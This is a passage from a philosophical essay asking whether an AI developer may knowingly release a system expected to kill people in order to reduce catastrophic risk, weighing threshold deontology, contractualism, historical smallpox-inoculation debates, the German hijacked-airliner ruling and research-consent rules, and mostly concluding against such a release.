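Kamm looks instead for three signs of intention, which she takes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. People who intend an effect look for ways to bring it about, try another way if the first fails, and avoid plans that conflict with it. The developer's managers would show these signs if they sought out uses where accidents were likely, provoked a failure after the system had run safely for a year, or refused a repair because preventing accidents would also prevent the lessons. If they would do none of these things, Kamm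 would probably say that they do not intend the accidents.

Liao argues that these signs are unreliable, giving the example of a man at a party whose mortal enemy asks him to pass a tray of nuts. The enemy doesn't know that the tray contains nuts to which he is deathly allergic. The man passes it intending to kill him, even though he had not been looking for a way to do so and would not try anything else if the enemy decided not to eat the nuts. Similarly, a developer might intend the accidents it expects even if it never went looking for them.

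Liao also doubts that Kamm's distinction matters morally. Suppose a man invites a rich friend to an expensive restaurant because the friend will insist on paying. His purpose is to enjoy the evening, and he may even refuse the friend's money at first, but he is still taking advantage of the friend. In the same way, managers who need the lessons from failures to make the release worthwhile are taking advantage of the people those failures will hurt. Liao thinks a commitment to prevent the harm at most makes this less bad.

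The party also differs from the release because the guests clean up the mess that would have spoiled the evening and share in the fun, while the lessons from an accident do nothing for the people it kills. Those lessons make up for the deaths only if benefits to some people can compensate for the deaths of others, which opponents of the release deny.

Kamm's distinction helps the engineers in the original running case least. They want the release in order to learn, so the lessons cannot be a secondary reason that merely answers an objection. Their best defence is still that they need the failures, not the deaths. The managers with mixed motives are in a better position only if sales and usefulness alone justify the 1,000 deaths, and then they did not need the lessons as a reason.

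## Whether a possible catastrophe can override the constraint

Even if the release would wrong its victims, by killing them or by using them to frighten governments, its supporters can argue that a catastrophe would be bad enough to justify the wrong. An *absolutist* about the constraint against killing rejects this argument however many lives are at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) associates absolutism with Kant, who endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". A *threshold deontologist* thinks the constraint holds only until enough is at stake.

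Robert Nozick avoided choosing between these positions. His *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) treats individual rights as limits on what anyone may do for the greater good, but in a footnote he left open whether people may violate rights to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010), Huemer says that Nozick comes close in this footnote to taking back the absolutism he seems to endorse elsewhere.

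According to Alexander (2000), in *Deontology at the Threshold*, the legal philosopher Michael Moore thinks that nobody may kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but that doing so becomes permissible, and perhaps required, when it would save enough people.

The political theorist Michael Walzer defended a similar exception for war in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He thought a country may deliberately attack civilians only in a *supreme emergency*, when defeat is close and would be an extraordinary kind of disaster. He believed Britain faced such an emergency early in the Second World War, when a Nazi victory seemed near and bombers were its only means of striking Germany. The emergency had passed by the later years of the war, when Britain did most of its bombing of German cities. An AI developer would struggle to show that its emergency was equally close. If the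 catastrophe it fears is years away, it has time to try alternatives that don't kill people.

### How much must be at stake

Thresholds are attractive because absolutism is hard to accept when everyone's life is at stake, but any threshold has to be set at a particular point. Ellis (1992), in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, imagines terrorists who will kill their hostages unless someone else commits a murder. Most threshold deontologists would forbid the murder if it saved only one hostage and, Ellis supposes, permit it if it saved 400. The murder must then become permissible at some number in between, and Ellis argues that nothing could make one number correct and the next one wrong.

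Ellis compares this with a driver who breaks the speed limit to get a heart-attack patient to hospital. Speed limits exist to protect life, so people can weigh the danger he creates against the life he may save, even if they disagree about how fast he may go. But for a deontologist, the wrongness of murder does not come from its consequences, so it is unclear how anyone could weigh it against a number of lives. Some people reply that a wise person would use judgement. Ellis answers that judgement needs a basis, and that appealing to it names the problem without solving it.

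Alexander's objection concerns cases just below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives and 999 people are in danger. Nobody may kill an innocent person to save them. But if someone puts one more person in danger, 1,000 lives are at stake and the killing becomes permissible. The extra person gains nothing from this, and the innocent person dies.

A natural fix is to ignore any danger that the killer created. This would matter for AI companies, because their own research may contribute to the risk of catastrophe. A company can remove its share of the danger by stopping that research, so it should not count that share as a reason to kill people.

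In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), Moore replies to the charge that the threshold is arbitrary. He argues that the more stringent obligation wins both below and above the threshold. The threshold is therefore the point at which the duty to prevent harm becomes more stringent than the constraint, rather than an exception added to rescue the theory. This explains why there is a threshold, but not how to measure stringency.

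A threshold can be fixed, meaning it is the same for every wrong, or sliding, meaning it rises with the seriousness of the wrong. If only the number of lives mattered once a fixed threshold was passed, saving 8 billion people could justify killing 7 billion. A sliding threshold might require an act to save at least 100 people for each person it killed. That looks rather like consequentialism with extra weight on the deaths one causes, and critics say threshold deontology risks collapsing into such a view.

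Johnson (2019) argues in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)* that a constraint still applies past the threshold where breaking it becomes right. He compares two people who each save 10,000 lives on balance. Claudia, a rich entrepreneur, saves 10,000 people by giving away a million dollars she will hardly miss. Janik saves 10,001 people from a bomb, but he can reach its detonator only by killing the innocent bystander who has it inside him. People would admire Claudia if she felt nothing but pride, but they would worry about Janik if he felt the same. Johnson thinks Janik should feel *tragic remorse*, a sense that he has compromised someone's dignity even though he did the right thing, and that he may owe reparations. On this view, the victim is not just a resource that Janik was free to use up, because the constraint still applies to him.

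By this standard, even a justified release would leave the developer with obligations to the victims. It would probably have to compensate their families and tell them honestly why it went ahead with the release. Staff who count on public alarm could hardly give that explanation, since the truth would discredit their campaign.

### A likely harm and an unlikely rescue

Janik knows that killing the bystander will stop the bomb, and most examples in this debate assume similar certainty. The release, however, would probably kill people soon, and its benefit is a small reduction in the probability of catastrophe. Suppose it would almost certainly kill 1,000 people and, setting aside the doubt about whether it would help at all, would lower that probability by 1 in 100,000. It would then save 80,000 lives in expectation, or 80 for each person killed. But it would have only one chance in 100,000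 of averting a catastrophe, and otherwise the 1,000 people would die without their deaths affecting whether humanity survived.

There are two ways to apply a threshold to such a case. One is to count expected lives, in which case the release would pass if the threshold were 50 lives saved for each life taken, but fail if it were 100. Because nobody can say which figure is right, the arbitrariness Ellis objects to matters far more here than it does for Janik, who saves 10,001 people by killing one.

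The other reading requires that the act will probably make the difference between catastrophe and survival. The release falls far short of this. The table shows how the two measures change with the size of the benefit, assuming the release kills 1,000 people in every case.

| Fall in the probability of catastrophe | Expected lives saved for each life lost | Chance that the release averts a catastrophe |
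|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 80 | 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 800,000 | 10% |

Counting expected lives makes the constraint very weak whenever someone can tell a plausible story about extinction. If 10²³ future lives are at stake, even a threshold of a million lives saved for each life taken would permit the release if it lowered the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 trillion. A constraint this weak would protect hardly anyone from people who believe they are saving the world. Counting expected lives is also open to the charge of fanaticism in a way that Moore's examples are not.

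However, the requirement that the act will probably make the difference is too strict. If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, no act can have more than a 10% chance of averting one, as the last row shows. The requirement would therefore forbid killing one person to remove the whole risk, which few threshold deontologists would accept. A better requirement is that the act would probably prevent the catastrophe if one was otherwise going to happen. Removing the whole 10% risk would meet this requirement, but the release would still fail it, because it would prevent only one in 10,000 of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur.

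Other writers on political violence give some support to such a requirement. *Can Terrorism Ever Be Morally Justified?* (Cassam, 2024) proposes five tests for a terrorist act, one of which is its likelihood of success. Walzer was more willing to gamble. He described the bombing of German cities as a wager in which Britain's leaders committed a definite crime to avoid an immeasurable evil, and he did not think they could be sure it would work. But he would not have allowed the wager if there was a reasonable chance of avoiding the evil another way.

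A series of acts can pass a test that each act fails on its own. Suppose 10,000 releases each lowered the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000 and killed 1,000 people. If their effects simply added up, the series would remove a 10% risk and kill 10 million people. Both the series and a single release would save 80 expected lives for each life lost. The improved version of the stricter requirement forbids each release alone but permits the series, because the series would prevent any catastrophe that was going to happen. Yet there would be a 90% chance that no catastrophe was going to happen and that the 10 million deaths had prevented nothing.

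The effects would not simply add up, because each disaster would kill as many people as the last, but the first would probably teach engineers and alarm governments far more than the thousandth. A developer could not use the imagined success of the whole series to defend a release that it did not intend, or was unable, to repeat 10,000 times.

### The skier and the long series

Deontologists have also written about the opposite uncertainty, in which someone does not know whether an act would break a constraint. In an example from *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006), a skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. An absolutist might think that shooting him is right if he is doing it on purpose and forbidden if he is unaware of the danger, but nobody can tell which is the case.

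Huemer considers three rules that an absolutist might follow. The first forbids any act that has any chance of killing an innocent person, which would leave people able to do almost nothing. The second forbids an act only if it is certain to kill an innocent person, so the constraint would almost never apply. The third forbids an act once the risk reaches a cut-off, such as a 10% chance that the skier is innocent.

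The cut-off creates a problem when there is a second skier. Suppose he threatens another ten people, and each skier has an independent 9% chance of being innocent. The rule permits shooting either skier but forbids shooting both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is about 17%. Now suppose the marksman can hit both skiers with a single bullet. It would be very strange if he could permissibly kill them only by using two.

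The same problem arises with AI, where the victims would clearly be innocent but it is uncertain who will die, or whether anyone will. Suppose a rule forbids anything with more than a 5% chance of killing someone, and a cautious release has a 1% chance. The rule permits each release, but 100 of them have about a 63% chance of killing at least one person, so it forbids the series. Huemer shows that a criminal court would face this difficulty every day. Even a legal system that convicts people on very strong evidence will punish some innocent people over millions of trials. If every jury had to keep the combined risk below the cut-off, the standard of proof would have to rise after each conviction. Similarly, a developer might find that its rivals' releases had already used up all the permissible risk.

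Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) reply in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* that a cut-off avoids these dilemmas if the constraint depends on what each individual is entitled to object to. The danger of wrongly killing one skier gives the other no extra grounds for complaint. So if the marksman may shoot each of them, he may shoot both.

This reply works well for the skiers but badly for the release. If everyone alive is equally exposed, each person's 1.25 in 10 million chance of dying is far below the 5% cut-off, so no individual's objection would be strong enough to forbid the release. A thousand such releases would kill about a million people but leave each person's risk at only 1.25 in 10,000. The series would not reach the cut-off until about 400 million people had died. A cut-off of one in a million would rule out the ninth release, but ordinary road traffic exposes people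 to larger risks than that every year.

Huemer gives a military example of the same problem. A soldier can end a war by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. He can also end it by letting a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. With a cut-off of 10% for each individual, the rule forbids the shot but permits destroying the city, because each resident of the ten cities has only a 10% chance of being killed.

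The table applies these rules to the release and to the cautious releases. "Possibly" means that a large enough benefit could justify going ahead.

| Rule | Release in the running case | One cautious release | 100 cautious releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never risk killing an innocent person | No | No | No |
| Avoid only certain killing | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
| Keep the chance of killing anyone below 5% | No | Possibly | No |
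| Keep each person's chance of being killed below 5% | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |

Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, accepts a cut-off, which is 50% in the simplest cases, but applies it to each choice separately. Many deontologists already think this way about certain wrongs, and would refuse to tell one lie even to save themselves from telling five later. On this view, the developer may make 100 cautious releases if it can decide on each separately, but must refuse if it can only approve all 100 or none, because the combined risk is 63%. The public faces the same danger either way. Tarsney admits that the equivalent result for the skiers is extremely counterintuitive but thinks absolutists have no better option.

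Tarsney also uses a chain of cases to challenge absolutism itself. It seems permissible to run a 1% risk of killing one innocent person in order to save ten. If so, 1,000 people may each do it, and one person may do it 1,000 times. It is hard to see why it should matter whether she acts over a lifetime or all at once, or whether she presses 1,000 buttons or one. Nor should it matter much if she knows that exactly ten people will die, or knows their names. In that case, she may knowingly kill ten innocent people to save 10,000, and absolutism is false.

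This argument does not justify the release, because every step in it assumes that the rescue will work. Imposing a thousand separate 1% risks of death would kill about ten people, but it would also save 10,000 for certain. The release would almost certainly cause harm, with only a tiny chance of a rescue. Repeating it could not add up to many rescues, because humanity can only be saved from the same catastrophe once.

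*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) discusses a proposal to ignore sufficiently improbable outcomes, which would let absolutists act despite remote risks of violating a duty. Like the similar rule for expected value, this proposal would also rule out the release, because the release has only a tiny chance of averting a catastrophe.

Huemer prefers to give up absolutism and weigh a possible violation by its probability. If killing someone is as hard to justify as failing to save 100 people, a 1% chance of killing someone needs an expected benefit of one life. The answer is the same whether releases are judged one at a time or as a long series. But the view still decides by counting expected lives, only with more weight on killing. Someone who wants the constraint to hold against a small chance of an enormous benefit has to accept some of the puzzles about series that Huemer's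 view avoids.

### The German ruling on hijacked airliners

After the September 11 attacks, Germany passed a law that allowed its armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if someone was going to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop the attack. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declared the law void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. It held that the state may not authorise shooting down a plane with innocent passengers or crew on board, even to save people on the ground.

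The Court's main reason was human dignity, which the German constitution treats as inviolable. The passengers are helpless, and a state that shoots them down to save others treats them as "mere objects" of its rescue operation. The constitution protects their lives equally even if they have only minutes to live. The Court also refused to regard the passengers as part of the weapon, and dismissed the suggestion that people accept the risk of being shot down when they board a plane as an "entirely preposterous fiction". The state must protect the people on the ground, but only by constitutional means.

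The judges were also concerned about uncertain facts. A pilots' association told them that fighter pilots can learn little about what is happening inside a suspicious plane, and that the hijackers' aims usually remain speculation until the end. A minister might therefore give the order too early. In 2003, an armed man had threatened to crash a stolen light aircraft into a skyscraper in Frankfurt. He turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed after the authorities met his demands. The Court thought uncertainty made killing passengers even less acceptable, but it did not say that certainty would have made it lawful.

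The ruling does not forbid all killing to save lives. The Court saw no violation of dignity in shooting down a plane that carried only attackers, since they are responsible for the danger and can end it by turning back. It struck down that part of the law too, but only because the federal government lacked the power to pass it. The Court did not decide whether someone who ordered or carried out the shooting down of passengers would be guilty of a crime. It decided what the law may authorise in advance, which is closer to a regulator writing rules for AI companies than to an engineer making one desperate choice.

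The comparison with AI fails in several ways. In shooting down the plane, the state deliberately kills particular people, whereas the developer does not know who will die. States permit many activities, such as driving, that will predictably kill people nobody can yet name. The constitutional ban on treating people as objects also binds the state, so it would apply more directly to a regulator who weakened safety rules than to a private company.

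In other respects the release is harder to defend than the shooting. Most of the passengers would probably have died anyway, while the developer's victims would have lived. The political route also depends on its victims' deaths, whereas shooting down the plane would save the people on the ground even if the plane were empty. And a minister has minutes to decide, while a developer may have months to look for a safer way to learn or to persuade governments.

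The most important difference is the scale of what the killing is meant to prevent. Some people had argued that citizens must sacrifice their lives if that is the only way to save the whole community from destruction. The Court declined to decide whether such a duty exists, because the aviation law dealt with crimes and accidents that did not threaten the state's survival. Its judgment sets a limit that would protect a few passengers even if thousands of people on the ground were in danger. It leaves open whether that limit should hold if the danger were the end of the society that made the law, let alone the end of humanity.

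## Consent and the distribution of the risk

The German judges protected the airline passengers as individuals, no matter how many people on the ground were in danger. A threshold compares totals, which do not show who bears a risk or who gains from it. A developer could meet the threshold and still be unable to explain to the people its system might kill why they should have to bear the danger.

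Under *contractualism*, a moral theory that Scanlon set out most fully in 1998, the developer must be able to justify the release to each of them. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) explains that, on this view, an act is right only if it follows from a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. Individuals may object only on their own behalf, so small complaints never add up to outweigh a large one. Someone who can either save Ann from a fatal illness or spare other people mild headaches should save Ann, however many other people there are. When people's interests conflict, the right choice is the one that makes the strongest individual complaint as weak as possible.

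The people who die because of the release would seem to have the strongest possible complaint. But beforehand nobody knows who they will be, and each person may face only a tiny risk. Contractualists disagree about which of these facts should count.

### Prospects beforehand and outcomes afterwards

Rüger illustrates the disagreement with a case from Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). A virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but leave each child with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of dying from the virus, so about 1,000 would die.

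Under *ex post* contractualism, which Scanlon originally defended, the strength of a person's complaint depends on what they end up suffering. If everyone gets the second vaccine, some child is practically certain to die, and that child has a stronger complaint than one with a paralysed leg, so the first vaccine is right. Under *ex ante* contractualism, which Frick defends, the strength of a complaint depends on the person's prospects before anyone acts. A 0.1% risk of death gives a child a weaker complaint than the certainty of a paralysed leg, so the second vaccine is right.

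Frick argues for his view by imagining that Ann is the only child. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine is worth 8 to her and the second 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the second. The same is true of every other child, so beforehand the second vaccine is in each child's interest, even for those who turn out to be unlucky. Scanlon later changed his position and credited Frick's work.

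The main objection to the ex post view is that it forbids too much. A new motorway will eventually kill someone, and that person's complaint is stronger than any driver's complaint about a slower journey without it. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) points out that the same reasoning makes most public policy hard to justify. It also warns that the ex ante view may permit too much, by recommending the same choices as ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

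Rüger objects that the ex ante view makes too much depend on ignorance. In Rüger's example, a villain holds 26 hostages in separate glass boxes and makes a bystander choose his target. He will either kill Zeta, whose box has thin glass, or fire at the other 25, whose thicker glass will crack and disfigure them, reducing each one's wellbeing by a twentieth. Contractualists would save Zeta. But when the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the thin one, each hostage's expected loss of wellbeing is about 3.8% if the villain fires at the thin box and about 4.8% if he fires at the others, so on Frick's view the bystander should let one hostage die. Rüger sees no reason why making the glass opaque should make that choice right.

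The objection matters for AI because a developer could make its release easier to justify by not finding out who would be hurt. Frick partly answers it by allowing the use of a vaccine that will fail some children when the test to identify them would be very expensive, since there are justifiable limits on what people must spend to find out. A developer that skipped a cheap survey of which hospitals would use its system could not appeal to those limits.

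### The same deaths, spread evenly or concentrated

Suppose the 1,000 deaths in the running case fall at random among 8 billion people, so each person bears a risk of 1.25 in 10 million. A catastrophe would kill everyone, so any fall in its probability lowers each person's risk by the same amount. Everyone is therefore better off ex ante if the probability falls by more than 1.25 in 10 million. A cost-benefit analysis has the same break-even point, so it agrees with the ex ante view in this case.

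If the same deaths all fall on a town of 100,000 people, each resident bears a 1% risk. The residents are worse off unless the probability of catastrophe falls by more than one percentage point, which is 80,000 times the break-even reduction. The table compares the two cases.

| Fall in the probability of catastrophe | Net lives saved in expectation | Each person's risk of death, if the deaths are spread evenly | Each resident's risk of death, if the deaths fall on the town |
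|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | −920 | rises by 1.15 in 10 million | rises by about 1 percentage point |
| 1 in 100,000 | 79,000 | falls by about 1 in 100,000 | rises by about 1 percentage point |
| 2 in 100 | about 160 million | falls by about 2 percentage points | falls by about 1 percentage point |

In the middle row, the release saves the same number of lives wherever the deaths occur. But if they occur in the town, the release exposes each resident to 1,000 times as much risk as it spares her, while people elsewhere benefit without facing that danger.

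The ex ante view does not quite give the residents a veto, because their complaint is the stronger one only when the probability of catastrophe falls by less than half a percentage point. If it fell by 0.6 points, each resident would be 0.4 points worse off on balance, but holding the system back would deny everyone else a benefit of 0.6 points, so everyone else would have the stronger complaint. The ex ante view still protects the residents far better than the expected-value formula does, and a contractualist who thinks doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it would protect them even more.

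The ex post view is likely to favour the victims in both cases. The release will almost certainly kill someone, but if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, holding it back has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of resulting in anyone's death.

Real accidents are more likely to harm particular groups than to affect everyone equally. A fault in ventilator software kills hospital patients, and a power cut in a heatwave kills mainly old people in one region. The developer's owners may live somewhere else. Anyone who defends the release on the grounds that everyone would share the risk equally therefore needs evidence that they would.

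### Bernoulli, d'Alembert and smallpox

Eighteenth-century mathematicians argued about whether to accept an immediate risk for a later benefit. Smallpox killed about one in eight of the people who caught it and caused about one in 13 of all deaths. Doctors could prevent it by *inoculation*, deliberately infecting someone with material from a smallpox sore. This usually caused a mild illness and lifelong immunity, but it sometimes killed. The French scientist Charles-Marie de La Condamine compared a 1-in-9 risk of dying from smallpox with a 1-in-300 risk of dying from inoculation. According to La Vie des idées, he thought this proved that a father should willingly expose his son to the smaller risk.

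In 1760 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli calculated the effect of smallpox inoculation on a whole generation. His work appears in English in *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox* (Bernoulli and Blower, 2004). He began with a table of deaths in the city of Breslau, which gave an average life of 26 years and 7 months. He calculated that without smallpox the average would have been 29 years and 9 months. If inoculation at birth freed everyone from smallpox but killed one child in 200, the average would still be 29 years and 7 months.

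Bernoulli also calculated how deadly inoculation could be before it cancelled out its own benefit. He estimated that 1,300 newborns would live a total of 34,605 years if smallpox remained in circulation and 38,706 years without it, so inoculation could kill about 10.6% of them before the gain disappeared. He thought the state would benefit even at that death rate, because the losses would fall on young children "useless to the State" and more people would reach adulthood.

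The French mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert accepted inoculation but not this argument for it. *Probabilistic thinking and evaluation of therapies* (Tröhler, 2020) describes his objection that a gain for the state does not persuade the individual who must risk death. In *On the Duration of Life*, d'Alembert imagined a lottery in which half the players die at once and the others live for another 100 years. Players would live 50 more years on average, longer than people of any age could then normally expect, yet hardly anyone would enter. He also pointed out that inoculation put a person at risk within a month, while the extra years came at the end of life, when illness might spoil them. He knew of no reliable way to adjust the calculation for this.

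Dietz and Heesterbeek (2002), in *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited*, quote a letter in which Bernoulli complained of d'Alembert's "enormous platitudes", and they agree that many of d'Alembert's criticisms were unreasonable. Inoculation was a good bet on Bernoulli's figures, since it cut the risk from about one in 13 to one in 200. But d'Alembert was right that an average cannot show this, because a lottery that nobody should enter could have the same average.

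His point about timing also applies to the release. Suppose the disaster would happen now and the catastrophe in 20 years. A woman of 30 who expects to live to 80 would lose 50 years if she died in the disaster and 30 if she died in the catastrophe. If she counts years of life, she needs the probability of catastrophe to fall by about 2.1 in 10 million, rather than 1.25. A man of 85 will almost certainly be dead in 20 years, so he bears the risk of the disaster and gains nothing for himself. He may care about his grandchildren, but strictly speaking, not everyone's prospects improve, even if the deaths fall at random.

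In 1760 Bernoulli faced a similar objection about people who would never have caught smallpox. He conceded in *Reflexions sur les avantages de l'inoculation* that exposing them to even a slight risk of death would be "tyrannical & impious". He answered that the risk was practically zero, and that nobody could tell in advance who these people were. The developer cannot give either answer to the man of 85, because it expects 1,000 deaths and knows that very old people are unlikely to benefit.

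Inoculation put at risk the same person it protected, and an adult could refuse it, though children had less choice. Bernoulli proposed inoculating the children in an orphans' hospital, except those with a medical reason against it, and publishing the results every year to convince the public. The orphans would at least have gained protection from smallpox, whereas the residents of the town would get almost nothing in return for their risk. Staff who count on public alarm would also be using the residents' deaths to persuade the public.

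### What the rules for research on people would require

Staff who want to learn from the release are proposing an experiment on people who have not volunteered. The Nuremberg Code and the Declaration of Helsinki guide medical experiments. American judges set out the Code in 1947, after trying Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners. The World Medical Association adopted the Declaration in 1964 and has revised it several times since.

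Companies routinely learn from their customers without following medical consent rules, and requiring signed consent for every software update would be unreasonable. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues that people cannot know all the effects of a new technology until society uses it, so its introduction is a social experiment. In 2016 he proposed 16 conditions for such experiments, partly adapted from medical ethics.

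The dispute over experiments on dangerous viruses is closer to the AI case, because those experiments could harm people far outside the laboratory. In 2011 two research groups announced that they had made a bird flu virus able to spread through the air between ferrets, in order to learn which mutations might let it spread between people. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani estimated that if ten American laboratories did such work for ten years, there was nearly a 20% chance that at least one worker would become infected. They cited estimates that such an infection had at least a 10% chance of spreading widely, which makes the overall risk of a wide outbreak about 2%. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the groups, replied that his laboratory's precautions made the danger far smaller. The United States paused funding for some of these experiments later that year and lifted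 the pause in 2017, with a new system of review.

The Nuremberg Code treats the voluntary consent of every subject as essential, which is impossible when 8 billion people are exposed. Häggström (2025) notes in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that no large engineering project could go ahead if every person had a veto. He concludes that AI companies need democratic consent from the whole population, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. Van de Poel similarly asks for approval by a democratically legitimate body, and for the people affected to be able to influence the experiment and withdraw from it.

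The developer would therefore have to publish its estimate of 1,000 deaths and seek approval from a legislature or a regulator with the authority to refuse. If the danger fell on one town, the developer could also ask the residents to vote. A vote would be better than nothing, but a majority cannot consent to a 1% risk of death on behalf of the neighbours who voted against it.

The Nuremberg Code permits an experiment only if other methods could not produce its results. Lipsitch and Galvani relied on this principle when they argued that researchers could learn more, at less risk, by studying single viral proteins or comparing existing strains of flu. Under this principle, the developer would have to identify what it expected to learn from the deaths and show that it could not learn this from laboratory tests or a small trial. This would be hard to show, since OpenAI learned a good deal from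 failures that killed nobody.

Under the Nuremberg Code, nobody may run an experiment if there is reason to believe that it will cause death or disabling injury, except perhaps when the doctors running it are also subjects. The release plainly breaks this rule. Its supporters could point out that trials of new cancer drugs go ahead even though some patients will probably die from the side effects. But those patients are already seriously ill, have agreed to take part and may benefit from the drug. Van de Poel's conditions include containing the risks and expanding gradually, so a developer who followed them would begin with a few users and watch the results closely.

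The scientist in charge of a medical experiment must be ready to stop it at any stage if continuing is likely to injure or kill a subject. To meet the same standard, a developer would need to monitor its system, decide in advance what would trigger a shutdown, and be able to carry one out. It could not do this if it had published the model for anyone to download. The estimate of 1,000 deaths makes sense only if they would come too quickly to stop or the developer means to let the system keep running after the first few. Staff who are relying on the deaths to alarm the public could not honestly promise to stop the system.

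The Declaration of Helsinki requires compensation and treatment for people whom research harms, and van de Poel asks for compensation when harm is irreversible. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism, which justifies a policy by people's prospects beforehand, cannot explain why victims are owed anything. A victim who complained could be told that the release was in her interest when the developer chose it, even though it later harmed her. This is a good reason not to judge policies by prospects alone.

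Compensation of $10 million for each death would come to $10 billion. That might bankrupt the developer, so it would have to set the money aside or buy insurance before the release. But if all 8 billion people benefited, they could cover the cost for $1.25 each. Supporters who say the release is in everyone's interest would have little reason to object to paying that. However, the money would go to the victims' families and could not make up for the victims' lack of consent.

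### The reply that nobody accepted the risk of catastrophe either

Supporters of the release could answer that nobody can consent to the risk of catastrophe on humanity's behalf either. If the developer holds its system back, everyone remains exposed to a danger they never agreed to. It seems one-sided to require consent for the smaller harm but not for the larger one.

The history of dangerous research supports part of this reply. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* describes how scientists building the first atomic bomb considered whether it might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly would have accepted a risk of about three in a million, and the public knew nothing about the risk. In 1999, physicists assessed whether a new particle collider might destroy the Earth. One group put the risk at no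 more than two in 100 million and called this a safe limit.

The physicist Adrian Kent objected that a risk of that size could mean 120 deaths in expectation, and that nobody would allow the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 members of the public. He wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to help set limits on acceptable risk well before it took place. Kent's argument counts against a release that will probably kill 1,000 people, but it counts far more strongly against a 10% risk of catastrophe.

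Still, the fact that people never consented to one danger does not mean they consent to another. A woman who lives beside a dangerous chemical plant has not agreed to let its owner test a new product in her street, even if the test might make the plant safer. Her complaint about the plant gives the owner a reason to repair or close it. An AI company whose own research adds to the risk of catastrophe is in much the same position as the owner.

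The reply is stronger when a government makes it. A government that did not create the danger may have to choose between two risks that not everyone has accepted, and it has some authority to choose for its citizens. The Declaration of Helsinki offers a guide for such choices. A legal representative may agree to research on someone who cannot consent, such as a young child or an unconscious patient, but the risk must be minimal if the research has no prospect of benefiting that person.

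By that standard, a government might accept a risk of 1.25 in 10 million for citizens who would each gain much more than they risked. It could not accept a 1% risk of death for the residents of one town in return for a benefit to them a thousand times smaller than that risk. It also could not accept risks on behalf of people in other countries, who would face them without having elected it.

No existing body has clear authority to accept such risks for everyone. In 2007 a committee of scientists searching for extraterrestrial life proposed that an international body "broadly representative of Humankind" should decide whether to send messages into space, but the proposal was never adopted. Biologists had more success in 1974, when a committee asked researchers to halt certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers paused them until a conference agreed on safety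 rules the following year.

A similar pause in AI would do less good if only one developer observed it, because its rivals could continue. But that developer could take its evidence to a legislature, which could restrict the dangerous research before anyone died.
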